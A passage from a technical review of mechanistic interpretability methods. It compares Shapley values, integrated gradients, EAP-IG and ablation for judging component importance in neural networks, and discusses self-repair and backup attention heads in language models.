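Sufficiency is a suitable criterion for explaining how the network can produce the answer. A mechanism that produces the answer by itself is a good explanation even if a second mechanism could replace it. Researchers often test sufficiency by transplanting activations. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* swaps a component's activation between two sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. If the predicted verb changes accordingly, the component counts as sufficient. But the rest of the network runs normally during this test, so the component may still need help from other parts.

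A network can also contain many sufficient sets. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes earlier work on small networks with toy tasks, where researchers could list every candidate circuit and found several that reproduced the same behaviour. A component missing from one sufficient set may therefore belong to another, so its absence from a proposed circuit does not show that it is unimportant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that a circuit can rarely be strictly necessary and sufficient, because many behaviours depend on distributed representations and redundant pathways.

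### The component receives a share of the total effect

Instead of asking whether a component is a cause, one can divide the total effect among all the components. The best-known rule for this is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It adds the components one at a time, records how much each one changes the metric when it arrives, and averages the result over every possible order. With two components, there are only two orders. Let v be the metric when only the listed components are present:

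```
Shapley(x1) = ½ × [v(x1) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(x1, x2) − v(x2)]

min(1, x1 + x2):   ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 1/2
x1(1 − x2):        ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (0 − 0) = 1/2
x1·x2(1 − x2):     ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (0 − 0) = 0
```

*Neuron Shapley* (2020) estimated Shapley values for single neurons to find the ones responsible for a network's successes and mistakes. These values are useful for ranking components, and a redundant pair cannot drop out of the ranking as it does under the but-for test.

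The table gives the verdicts on x1 when both components are actually present. Every row except the last considers only complete removals.

| Criterion | min(1, x1 + x2) | x1(1 − x2) | x1·x2(1 − x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task fails without it | No | No | No |
| Removing it matters under some contingency | Yes | Yes | No |
| Actual cause, original and updated versions | Yes | No | No |
| Actual cause, modified version | Part of a cause | No | No |
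| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Necessary element of a sufficient set | Yes | No | No |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| IG score | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

#### Where Shapley values and IG differ

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) explains the difference geometrically. With two components, IG follows the diagonal of the square of possible combinations, while the Shapley value follows its edges. Only IG passes through the inside of the square, so only IG gives x1 credit in x1·x2(1 − x2). If one splits each component into many tiny steps, the sum of the steps' Shapley values approaches the component's IG score for any smooth function.

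The two methods agree on min(1, x1 + x2) only because the components are symmetric. In min(1, 2·x1 + x2), either component alone is still enough for a metric of 1, so both have a Shapley value and a responsibility of 1/2. But IG scores x1 at 2/3 and x2 at 1/3, because x1 raises the metric twice as fast as x2 until the metric reaches 1.

IG can even give no credit to an indispensable component. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the function min(x1, x2) with x1 = 5, x2 = 1 and a baseline of zero. Along the straight path, x2 is always the smaller value, so it gets the whole score of 1 and x1 gets 0. But setting either of them to 0 lowers the function from 1 to 0, so the Shapley values are 1/2 each. (The paper prints 2.5 and −1.5, which would be correct only if an absent variable dropped out of the minimum instead of becoming 0.)

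Axioms don't settle whether Shapley values or integrated gradients (IG) are better. Sundararajan and Najmi characterise each method by a list of axioms, and the two lists differ in one item. If the function never decreases in a variable, the Shapley list requires that the variable's score never fall when its value rises. The IG list instead requires that scores be proportional to the variables' values whenever the function depends only on their sum. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found gaps in this and other claims that a set of axioms uniquely determines IG. The claims rely on results from economics about functions that never decrease, a condition neural networks don't meet. They hold with an additional axiom, but a researcher still has to decide whether to accept it.

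### Should the shares add up to the total?

IG scores and Shapley values both have attribution completeness, meaning that they add up to the total effect. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether this is desirable. Sceptics doubt that any sensible method can achieve it, and they see no reason to care about the gradient near the baseline, which is far from the network's actual state. Defenders reply that scores need some normalisation, and that unbounded numbers are not really attributions.

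The defenders are right that single ablation effects don't divide up the total. In the product x1·x2, for example, they add up to 2 although the metric is 1. However, attribution completeness doesn't bound any single score. In 100·x1(1 − x2), IG gives the components 50 and −50, which correctly add up to 0, and a factor larger than 100 would make both scores larger in magnitude. Bounded scores, in turn, need not satisfy attribution completeness. Degrees of responsibility always lie between 0 and 1 but have no fixed sum, and after the 11–0 election they add up to 11/6.

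Dividing a fixed total among components can also hide whether a component is indispensable or has a substitute. IG and the Shapley value give each component 1/2 in both x1·x2, where removing either one destroys the result, and min(1, x1 + x2), where either one is enough. The degree of responsibility, by contrast, is 1 for each component in the product and 1/2 in the redundant case.

The sceptics' complaint about the baseline fits the blocked component well. In x1(1 − x2), three quarters of x1's score comes from the half of the path nearest the baseline, where x2 blocks x1 least. But in min(1, x1 + x2), x1's entire score comes from that half, so ignoring that half would remove the only sign that x1 can do the task.

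### A high correlation does not make every score right

Researchers often judge an attribution method by how well its scores correlate with ablation effects. This tests the whole list of scores and says little about any one component. Suppose that ten components have these single ablation effects and scores:

```
effects:  10  8  6  0  0  0  0  0  0  0
scores:   10  8  6  3  0  0  0  0  0  0
```

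The means are 2.4 and 2.7. The squared deviations from them sum to 142.4 and 136.1, and the products of the deviations sum to 135.2. The correlation is therefore 135.2 / √(142.4 × 136.1), or about 0.97. Yet the fourth component has half the score of the third and no effect. A circuit made of the four highest-scoring components would include it.

Even a perfect correlation would not rule this out. If each component's score equaled its effect plus 5, the correlation would be exactly 1, yet all seven inert components would score 5.

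The comparison also treats single ablation as the ground truth. If ablating the fourth component has no effect because another component can replace it, its score of 3 may reflect a real contribution to the task. If the score is instead a path artefact, it is a false positive by every removal-based criterion in the table, but the correlation is still 0.97.

### Causal importance in parameter decomposition

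Some researchers have replaced attribution scores with a definition of importance based on which components can be removed together. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits a network's weight matrices into simple pieces called subcomponents. For each input, every subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1. During training, the method simultaneously multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1, and penalises any change in the network's output. A second penalty, the sum of |g|^p for some positive p, pushes the importances towards 0. A subcomponent can therefore have an importance of 0 only if it can be shrunk or removed, along with any of the other unimportant ones, without changing the output.

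This definition gives a different result from single ablation for min(1, x1 + x2). If both components had an importance of 0, the method could remove both, and the metric would fall to 0. To keep the metric at 1 under every permitted combination, the two importances must add up to at least 1. The definition doesn't determine how that total is split. The penalty is smallest when one component has all the importance if p is below 1, and when each has 1/2 if p is above 1. Bushnaq and colleagues allow values of p in either range, so whether a redundant component counts as important could depend on a training setting.

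In x1(1 − x2), the blocked component x1 gets an importance of 0, and x2 gets 1 because it keeps the metric down. In x1·x2(1 − x2), x2 also gets 1, because shrinking it partway raises the metric above 0. Partial ablation therefore reintroduces the intermediate states that produce path artefacts in IG, although here x2 rather than x1 gets the credit.

Bushnaq and colleagues note that a subcomponent can be causally important in their sense even when the output does not causally depend on it in Lewis's sense, because the rest of the network may compensate for its removal. They expect their importance values to be much more accurate than gradient-based attributions, including IG. Their comparison with an older gradient-based decomposition method is only weak evidence for this. In one toy network, the older method split a matrix into 100 parts where the new one found a single block, but they attribute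 the error to a badly chosen setting rather than to the use of gradients.

A successor method, described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), tests the combinations more strictly by also searching for the partial ablations that do the most damage. It requires every subset that contains the important components to be sufficient. If two components cancel each other out, so that removing both is harmless but removing either one alone is not, the method counts both as important. A test that only removed the pair would miss them.

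Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. On average, 205 of about 10,000 active subcomponents had an importance above 0 at each position in the text. But removing some combinations of the remaining subcomponents changed the model's predictions. A 20-step search for the most harmful ablation led to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions, and a 160-step search raised it to 25.3. The researchers don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, which leaves open in how many combinations a component must be irrelevant to count as unimportant.

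## How far do the methods disagree in trained networks, and how much is due to the way a component is removed?

Integrated gradients (IG) and single ablation can disagree even on functions of two inputs, but finding out how often they do requires trained networks. In 2024, Hanna and colleagues scored the edges of GPT-2 small on six tasks, including IOI, subject-verb agreement, and naming the country of a capital city. They ablated each edge by replacing its value with the one from a corrupted prompt. They also estimated the effects of these ablations with EAP, which uses a single gradient, and EAP-IG, which averages gradients over blended prompts.

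On every task, EAP-IG's scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the ablation effects, and EAP's correlation was lower. But EAP's ranking of all the edges was closer to the ablation ranking than EAP-IG's was. Hanna and colleagues measured this with the Kendall correlation, which depends on how many pairs of edges two rankings put in the same order. Both results can be true because a few edges with large effects dominate the Pearson correlation but hardly affect the Kendall correlation. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, and only 0.3 percent of them include any of the 50 most important edges.

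The order of the unimportant edges makes little difference to a circuit, so Hanna and colleagues also compared the top-ranked edges. EAP-IG's top edges overlapped more with ablation's than EAP's did, but only in lists of fewer than about 50 edges. EAP-IG did not consistently estimate the ablation effects more accurately than EAP, and the errors of both methods were much larger than the difference between them.

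### Why less accurate scores can give a better circuit

EAP-IG still gave circuits that were at least as faithful as EAP's, and on some tasks far more so. Hanna and colleagues measured faithfulness by giving every edge outside the circuit its corrupted value:

```
faithfulness = (M(circuit) − M(corrupted)) / (M(full model) − M(corrupted))
```

A value of 1 means the circuit does the task as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model on the corrupted prompt.

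On subject–verb agreement, ranking one crucial edge correctly mattered more than ranking thousands of minor ones correctly. Circuits for this task need the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block (a layer of neurons that follows the attention heads). EAP-IG gave this edge a high score, but EAP did not. Many heads in EAP's circuits also had no remaining input, so Hanna and colleagues pruned them, which left nothing of the circuits with 100 and 200 edges. EAP's circuits stayed completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges.

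The faithfulness test also differs from single ablation because it corrupts all the edges outside the circuit together, which is 99 percent of them when the circuit keeps 1 percent. The gradients near the corrupted end of EAP-IG's path come from a model in a similar state, so they may be a better guide to what an edge does inside a small circuit. One comparison by Hanna and colleagues fits this explanation. Averaging just two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the corrupted prompt, gave circuits about as faithful as EAP-IG's on every task except subject–verb agreement.

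A redundant edge could therefore have a high EAP-IG score and belong in a faithful circuit even if ablating it alone has no effect. But EAP-IG isn't generally better than ablation. On IOI, circuits based on exact ablation effects quickly reached a faithfulness above 0.8, while those based on EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6 when the metric was the logit difference.

### What later benchmarks found

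EAP-IG is still widely used, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, recommends it as the default. The main comparison of such methods is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which covers four tasks and four language models of up to 8 billion parameters. *MIB* measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, and summarises the resulting curve with two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so it is higher for circuits that do the task better, even when they outperform the full model. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it is lower for circuits that behave more like the full model.

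Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to do IOI with a known circuit. For this model they reported the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. The results below are for the EAP-IG version that blends the input embeddings.

| Test | Exact single-edge ablation | EAP-IG | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small (CMD) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
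| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.44 |

EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark. The exact effects of single ablations did much worse than EAP-IG in three of these four tests, although we would expect them to do at least as well if EAP-IG's scores were only estimates of those effects. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they ran the slow exact method on fewer examples. They also point out that the effect of ablating edges one at a time may be a poor guide to the effect of ablating many together. However, a method that learns which edges to remove together didn't come first either.

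*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested eight new methods on the same benchmark. Two of the strongest were built on EAP-IG. One averaged the scores of several EAP variants with those of a learned mask, and raised the CPR for IOI on GPT-2 small to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG. The other removed edges whose scores changed sign between samples, and had especially good CMD scores.

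EAP-IG does less well when the circuit has to be very small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared it with ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and permanently removes each one if the metric stays within a set tolerance. For the four larger of five models, EAP-IG circuits with as many edges as ACDC's reached only 2 to 15 percent of the full model's accuracy, whereas ACDC's reached 79 to 99 percent. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to be faithful. ACDC measures conditional ablation effects, because it tests each edge with the rejected edges already removed. If two edges are redundant, it can remove one and then keep the other, because removing both would change the metric too much.

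*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) introduces an alternative to exact single ablation that searches for important sets of heads. In tests on five tasks in three language models, removing the circuits it found reduced performance more than removing those found by EAP-IG, and at least as much as removing those found by exact single-head ablation. In the IOI circuit, single ablation gave the name-mover heads an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74, because the backups compensate when the name-movers are missing. When downstream heads were held at their original values, the name-movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 against 0.60 for the backups.

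### Removing every connection in a fly-vision network

Circuit benchmarks test whole sets of components, so they don't show how often a single component gets a high IG score without a matching ablation effect. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) compared IG scores and ablation effects directly in flyvis, a network small enough to test exhaustively. Flyvis models the visual system of a fruit fly and has learned to estimate motion in videos. Its wiring follows a map of real fly neurons, with 604 connections that each stand for all the contacts from one cell type to another.

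Dhawan removed each of the 604 connections, one at a time, in ten trained versions of the network. The main task metric, B0, measures how strongly the network's output points in the true direction of a moving striped pattern. A second metric, B1, uses a pattern that makes the network report the reverse direction. To remove a connection, Dhawan replaced its signal with zero, with its average over other videos (the held-out mean), or with its signal during the other task.

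For IG, Dhawan scaled all the connections together from the baseline to their trained strengths (a joint path). The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between the scores and the ablation effects on B0. It also gives the precision, the share of a method's top 20 connections that are also in ablation's top 20, averaged over both metrics.

| Method | Baseline | Replacement in ablation | Rank correlation, B0 | Precision, top 20 |
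|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Zero | Zero | 0.777 | 0.473 |
| IG | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.122 | 0.440 |
| IG | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.565 | 0.505 |
| First-order EAP | Zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| First-order EAP | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.190 | 0.485 |
| First-order EAP | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.884 | 0.655 |

A mismatched baseline explains much of the disagreement in the full rankings. With held-out replacement, matching the baseline raised IG's correlation from 0.122 to 0.565 and EAP's from 0.190 to 0.884. Dhawan concludes that the discrepancy is largely a mismatch between the causal question and how the scores are built, and the results support this well for EAP.

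For IG, a substantial disagreement remains after matching. Numerical error is an unlikely cause, because the sum of the scores was typically off by no more than about 0.6 percent of the network's normal output. A more likely cause is the joint path, along which IG weakens all the connections together. IG averages over these weakened states, so its scores also reflect what a connection does when the others are partly missing. EAP instead takes its gradient with every connection at full strength, which is also where single ablation starts.

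Matching made even less difference to the connections that IG ranked highest. It raised the precision from 0.440 to 0.505, which is about one more connection out of 20. Across all the replacements Dhawan tried, the precision stayed between 0.44 and 0.51, so about half of IG's top 20 were not in ablation's top 20. That is far better than chance, which would give 0.03. The AUROC for finding ablation's top 20 was also high, at 0.947 for IG with the held-out baseline. But because there are 584 other connections, this AUROC means that IG ranked an average of 31 of them above a connection from ablation's top 20.

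A connection that ablation ranks 21st can still have a clear effect, so these figures don't mean that half of IG's top connections are disputed components. The ablation rankings also differ from one another. On average, only 6.6 connections for B0 and 5.3 for B1 were in the top 20 under all three replacements.

Dhawan also tested the rankings by keeping only the top connections and setting the rest to zero. The network needed a median of 320 connections to reproduce its behaviour, whether Dhawan ranked them by IG or by the true effect of ablating each one alone. With EAP's ranking, it needed all 604. EAP predicted the effects of single ablations better than IG did, but its ranking was less useful for building a circuit, much as Hanna and colleagues' results for GPT-2 small would suggest.

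### When can we trust an ablation that shows no effect?

The methods disagree about a component when IG flags it but removing it doesn't hurt task performance, so the disagreement depends on the ablation as much as on the IG score. An ablation can show no effect because of the replacement value, a coding error, or a metric that cannot detect the change.

#### The replacement value

One independent researcher nearly published a circuit that depended on zero ablation. The circuit contained a feature in the language model Gemma-2-2B that responds to repeated words. Zeroing the output of attention head 3 in layer 12 reduced the feature's activation by 57 percent, while replacing the output with its average raised the activation by 7 percent. This result covers one head in one model, but it shows that whether a head seems to matter can depend on the replacement value. Zero ablation puts the model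 in a state that never occurred in training, which may explain the larger effect.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing adds false information, which can make later layers treat the prompt as a different one or can conflict with the output of other components. To limit spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's activation with the constant that does the least damage:

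```
a* = the value of a that minimises  E[ L( f(x, with a in place of a_i), f(x) ) ]
```

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for prompt x, L measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from f(x), and E is the average over prompts. The search for the constant a* uses gradient descent and usually starts from the component's average activation. Replacing the activation with any constant deletes all the information it carries about the prompt, so if another constant does more damage than a*, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

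On IOI, optimal ablation of the median head or MLP block caused 11 percent as much loss as zero ablation, 33 percent as much as mean ablation, and 18 percent as much as replacing its activation with one from a random other prompt. By Li and Janson's reasoning, most of the damage from those three common methods is spoofing. The choice of method also changes which components seem most important. The rank correlation with counterfactual replacement, which many researchers prefer, was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

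Spoofing is mainly a reason to doubt large effects. Li and Janson's loss rises with any change in the predictions, so if zeroing a component doesn't raise it, that is strong evidence that the component is unimportant. But this reasoning fails for the logit difference, which can go up as well as down. If deletion lowers it by 0.3 and spoofing raises it by 0.3, the ablation shows no effect even though the component was helping.

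#### The replacement value is part of the question

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that there is often no single correct way to replace a removed component's activation. They retested Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, which had originally recovered 87 percent of the model's logit difference. When they ablated edges instead of whole heads, the median recovery was well over 100 percent. Replacing activations with those from other prompts instead of with averages lowered the scores. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100 percent or below 0.

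They found a clearer example in a tiny transformer whose algorithm was known exactly, because a program called Tracr had compiled it from code. At each position in a text, this model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only positional information, which is the same for every text. Setting the edge to zero destroys this information and breaks the model, but replacing its value with the one from another text changes nothing because the two values are identical.

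The edge would therefore be a disputed component for anyone who used IG with a zero baseline but ablated with values from other texts. Both results would be correct, because zero ablation tests whether the model needs the edge at all, while the other replacement tests whether the edge carries information that differs between texts. Miller and colleagues also ran three automatic methods for finding circuits, one of which relied on gradients. All three recovered the correct circuit perfectly when that circuit was defined using the same replacement as the methods.

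#### Mistakes in the code

An ablation can also remove the wrong thing. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's attention heads into one list and multiplies it by a matrix that mixes them. To ablate a single head, its part of the list must be zeroed before the mixing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that instead zeroed part of the mixed output, which removes a little of every head's contribution.

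Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The task was to copy a sequence of four words. For example, the correct next word after "river chair lamp stone. river chair lamp" is "stone". The two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. On DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001. A researcher using code like this could easily conclude that an important head has no effect and that IG was wrong to flag it.

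#### A metric at its ceiling

Accuracy doesn't change when an ablation lowers the model's confidence but leaves its top answer the same, so a large effect can go undetected when the model is almost always right. GPT-2 small copied the word correctly in 99.5 percent of Huang's examples. On an arithmetic task, the model got every problem wrong, so no ablation could lower its accuracy.

Huang therefore measured the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered this logarithm by 0.41 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. A typical probability of 0.44 would fall to about 0.29, and a drop of that size could easily leave accuracy unchanged.

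Probabilities have a ceiling too. If the model chooses between two words and the logit difference falls from 10 to 7, the probability of the right word falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9991. The logit difference is the safer metric when a model is very confident, because it has no ceiling.

Even with a suitable metric, one needs to know how large an effect randomly chosen heads have. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and their average effects mostly lay between −0.03 and 0.11, compared with 0.41 for the five most important heads. An effect of 0.05 would therefore be hard to tell from that of random heads. Even an effect far above this range need not be specific to the task. Removing the five most important heads also hurt arithmetic, though less than copying, and in GPT-2 small this difference was not reliably larger than for randomly chosen heads.

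### Do the two methods nearly always agree?

Some practitioners think the choice of method hardly matters. In their experience, gradient-based scores, especially with IG, are almost identical to the effects of ablating each component, which is why people use EAP instead of slower methods such as ACDC. Hanna and colleagues report correlations above 0.8, which partly support this view. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports correlations above 0.9995, but these aren't evidence for it because IG on a component's own path equals the ablation effect by definition.

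The methods agree less in recent language models. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied how a hint in the prompt changes a model's reasoning. They trained a small module to add a vector, called an edit, to the model's activations at each word, so that the model responds as if the hint had been added or removed. They then scored the edits with IG along a joint path and compared the scores with the effects of removing edits one at a time. The median rank correlation was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

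Even these correlations may be too high. Each covered only ten edits, five that Im and colleagues chose for their high IG scores and five chosen at random, and comparing extreme cases with ordinary ones tends to raise a correlation. The size of the edit alone, without any gradient, had correlations of 0.36 and 0.53.

Agreement also depends on the task. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) scored attention heads with ten-step IG, moving one head at a time, on nine model-task combinations. They measured the error for the five components with the largest ablation effects, as a share of the range of those effects. On IOI, the error was 3 to 7 percent in three of the four models, but on factual recall tasks it was 32 to 64 percent. IOI is one of the most studied tasks, so practitioners may have based their view of how well the methods agree on unusually favourable cases.

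An exact integral along a head's own path would leave no error, so using only ten steps may explain some of these errors. Something else probably contributed for IOI on Pythia-410M, the one model where the error on this task was large, because the error was 17 percent with ten steps and 19 percent with about 40. One possibility is a difference between what the IG code and the ablation code changed.

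Agreement between the methods also depends on the model, at least for the single-gradient estimate. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared this estimate with activation patching in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.09 in π0.5. IG avoids some failures of a single gradient, so it might have agreed better with patching in π0.5, but the comparison did not include it.

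| Source | Network | How IG moves components | Agreement with single ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues | GPT-2 small, six tasks | Together | Pearson correlation above 0.8 |
| Im and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B-it | Together | Median rank correlation 0.58 |
| Im and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Together | Median rank correlation 0.68 |
| Dhawan | flyvis, matched held-out baseline | Together | Rank correlation 0.57 for B0 and 0.39 for B1 |
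| Zhang and Wang | Nine combinations of model and task | One at a time | Error of 3 to 64 percent for the top five |

The two methods usually point to many of the same components, as the practitioners say, but "almost identical" is too strong. A correlation of 0.6 or 0.8 may be good enough for making a rough list of candidates, but it is much weaker evidence about any particular component.

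## Can a component matter if removing it changes nothing?

The clearest evidence that a component can matter even if removing it has little effect comes from the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name-mover heads, the margin for "Mary" over "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads made up for most of the loss. Wang and colleagues had already found these eight heads and called them backup name-movers.

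Gong and colleagues measured each backup head's direct contribution, which is the part of the logit difference that comes from the head's output without passing through any later component. Together, the eight backups contributed 0.57 in the intact model and 1.68 after the name-movers were removed. The backups therefore produced much of the logit difference after the removal, although its total size had hardly changed.

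Removing the name-movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Single ablations therefore capture only about half of these eleven heads' combined effect on the task.

To test whether the backups' increased contribution kept the margin from falling further, Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers again but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57, for a total drop of about 0.85 instead of 0.28. The backups' response also grew step by step as more name-movers were removed, while randomly chosen heads did not respond.

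This is a case of preemption, like Suzy's rock reaching the bottle before Billy's. The name-movers help produce the answer in the intact model, even though other heads would largely replace them if they were removed. An explanation of how the model actually reaches "Mary" would be wrong if it left them out.

### How networks compensate for a missing part

Researchers call it self-repair when other parts of a network change after an ablation and restore some of the lost behaviour. Self-repair also happens in larger models and on other tasks. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then compared every later layer's direct contribution to the model's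 top answer before and after the replacement.

In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. Several later MLP layers also lowered the top answer's logit less than before. For ablations in the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups come from dropout.

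Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They measure self-repair as

```
self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct contribution
```

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, an effect called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from word to word that the logit sometimes rose after an ablation.

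Repair is usually incomplete, so ablating an important head usually still has some effect. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate of their importance may not change which ones a researcher identifies. Ablation is more likely to miss borderline components, and components in narrow tasks where repair can be complete.

Both studies compare ablation with direct contributions, not with integrated gradients (IG). This matters because a gradient includes effects along every route from a component to the output, even those through the parts that compensate. If those parts already respond to small changes, their response lowers the IG score as well as the ablation effect. Whether self-repair produces a disputed component therefore depends on how the network compensates.

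#### Normalisation

Some self-repair requires no other component to change its output. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the sum of all its components' outputs by a number proportional to the size of that sum. If an ablation shrinks the sum, the model divides by a smaller number, which magnifies everything that is left. With S as the divisor before the ablation and S′ as the divisor after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

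```
change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit
                + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution
```

Suppose the right word has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2 percent change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct contribution on average, but they consider the figure only a rough guide. The rescaling is not the main cause of the IOI result, because the backups still showed about 80 percent of the growth in their ablation effects when Gong and colleagues kept the divisors at their original values.

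When normalisation compensates for an ablated head, that is a side effect of the model's arithmetic, so it is not evidence that the model has a backup. The head still contributed before it was ablated.

#### Attention

An attention head gives each earlier position in the text a score, and a function called softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the values stored at those positions. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows how softmax can hide an influential score.

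Take three positions with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values 1, 1 and 0:

```
intact:               0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1
first score ablated:    0 × 1 +   1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1
second score ablated:   1 × 1 +   0 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1
both scores ablated:    0 × 1 +   0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0
```

Ablating one score moves its weight to the other position, which holds the same value. The head has to use the third position only if both scores are ablated. A component that helps set only one score would therefore look unimportant, even though the output depends on the two scores together.

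The gradient misses this too. Let s_j be the weight of position j, a_j its score, and g_j the rate at which the output z changes with that weight. Then

```
∂z/∂a_j = s_j × Σ s_k (g_j − g_k),   summed over the other positions k
```

For the first position, this is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0. Raising the first score takes weight from an equally useful position, so the gain and the loss cancel.

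IG can avoid the problem if it changes both scores together and starts from a suitable baseline. Suppose the third position has nearly all the weight at the baseline. As the two scores rise together, the output goes from about 0 to 1, and by symmetry each score gets about 1/2. But if neither score differs between the baseline and the actual prompt, IG gives both 0. IG would also miss a score if it changed only that score, because the result would be the same as for single ablation.

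Edin and colleagues tested the effect in Llama-3.2 1B, using prompts that ask whether a claim is true. They selected influential attention weights for which at least two positions had a weight above 0.01 and nearly the same effect on the output. Ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each separately. Since they selected cases where they expected this, the comparison confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. However, they found such cases in every input across several models and datasets, with averages from 65 to 1,200 per input.

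They also changed how gradients pass through the model, so that softmax shifts and normalisation hide less. On the *MIB* benchmark, the resulting circuits had an average circuit performance ratio of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG. These circuits did the task better than EAP-IG's but were about equally close to the full model's behaviour.

Softmax may not be the main reason for this improvement. Edin and colleagues also used their method to score the words in a prompt, then measured how much the prediction worsened when they removed the highest-scoring words. For Llama-3.2 1B, leaving out the softmax correction lowered this measure by 0.01 to 0.04 on six datasets, while leaving out the normalisation correction lowered it by 0.07 to 0.34.

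### Active redundancy and dormant backups

In the example, both attention scores are in use on the intact prompt, as are both components in min(1, x1 + x2), so the redundancy is active. A dormant backup instead contributes little until another component is missing. IG can credit actively redundant components but may miss a dormant backup completely.

EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the difference between a component's outputs on the corrupted and clean prompts, so a component with the same output on both scores 0, whatever its gradient.

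A small example shows the consequences. Let u be the evidence for the right name, which is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. A main component x copies u, and a backup b becomes active only if x falls short of u by more than 1/2:

```
x = u
b = 2 × max(0, u − x − 1/2)
M = x + b
```

On the clean prompt, x is 1, b is 0, and the metric M is 1. As EAP-IG blends the two prompts, u and x rise together, so b stays at 0. The gradient of M with respect to x is 1 along the whole path, so x scores 1 in absolute value and b scores 0.

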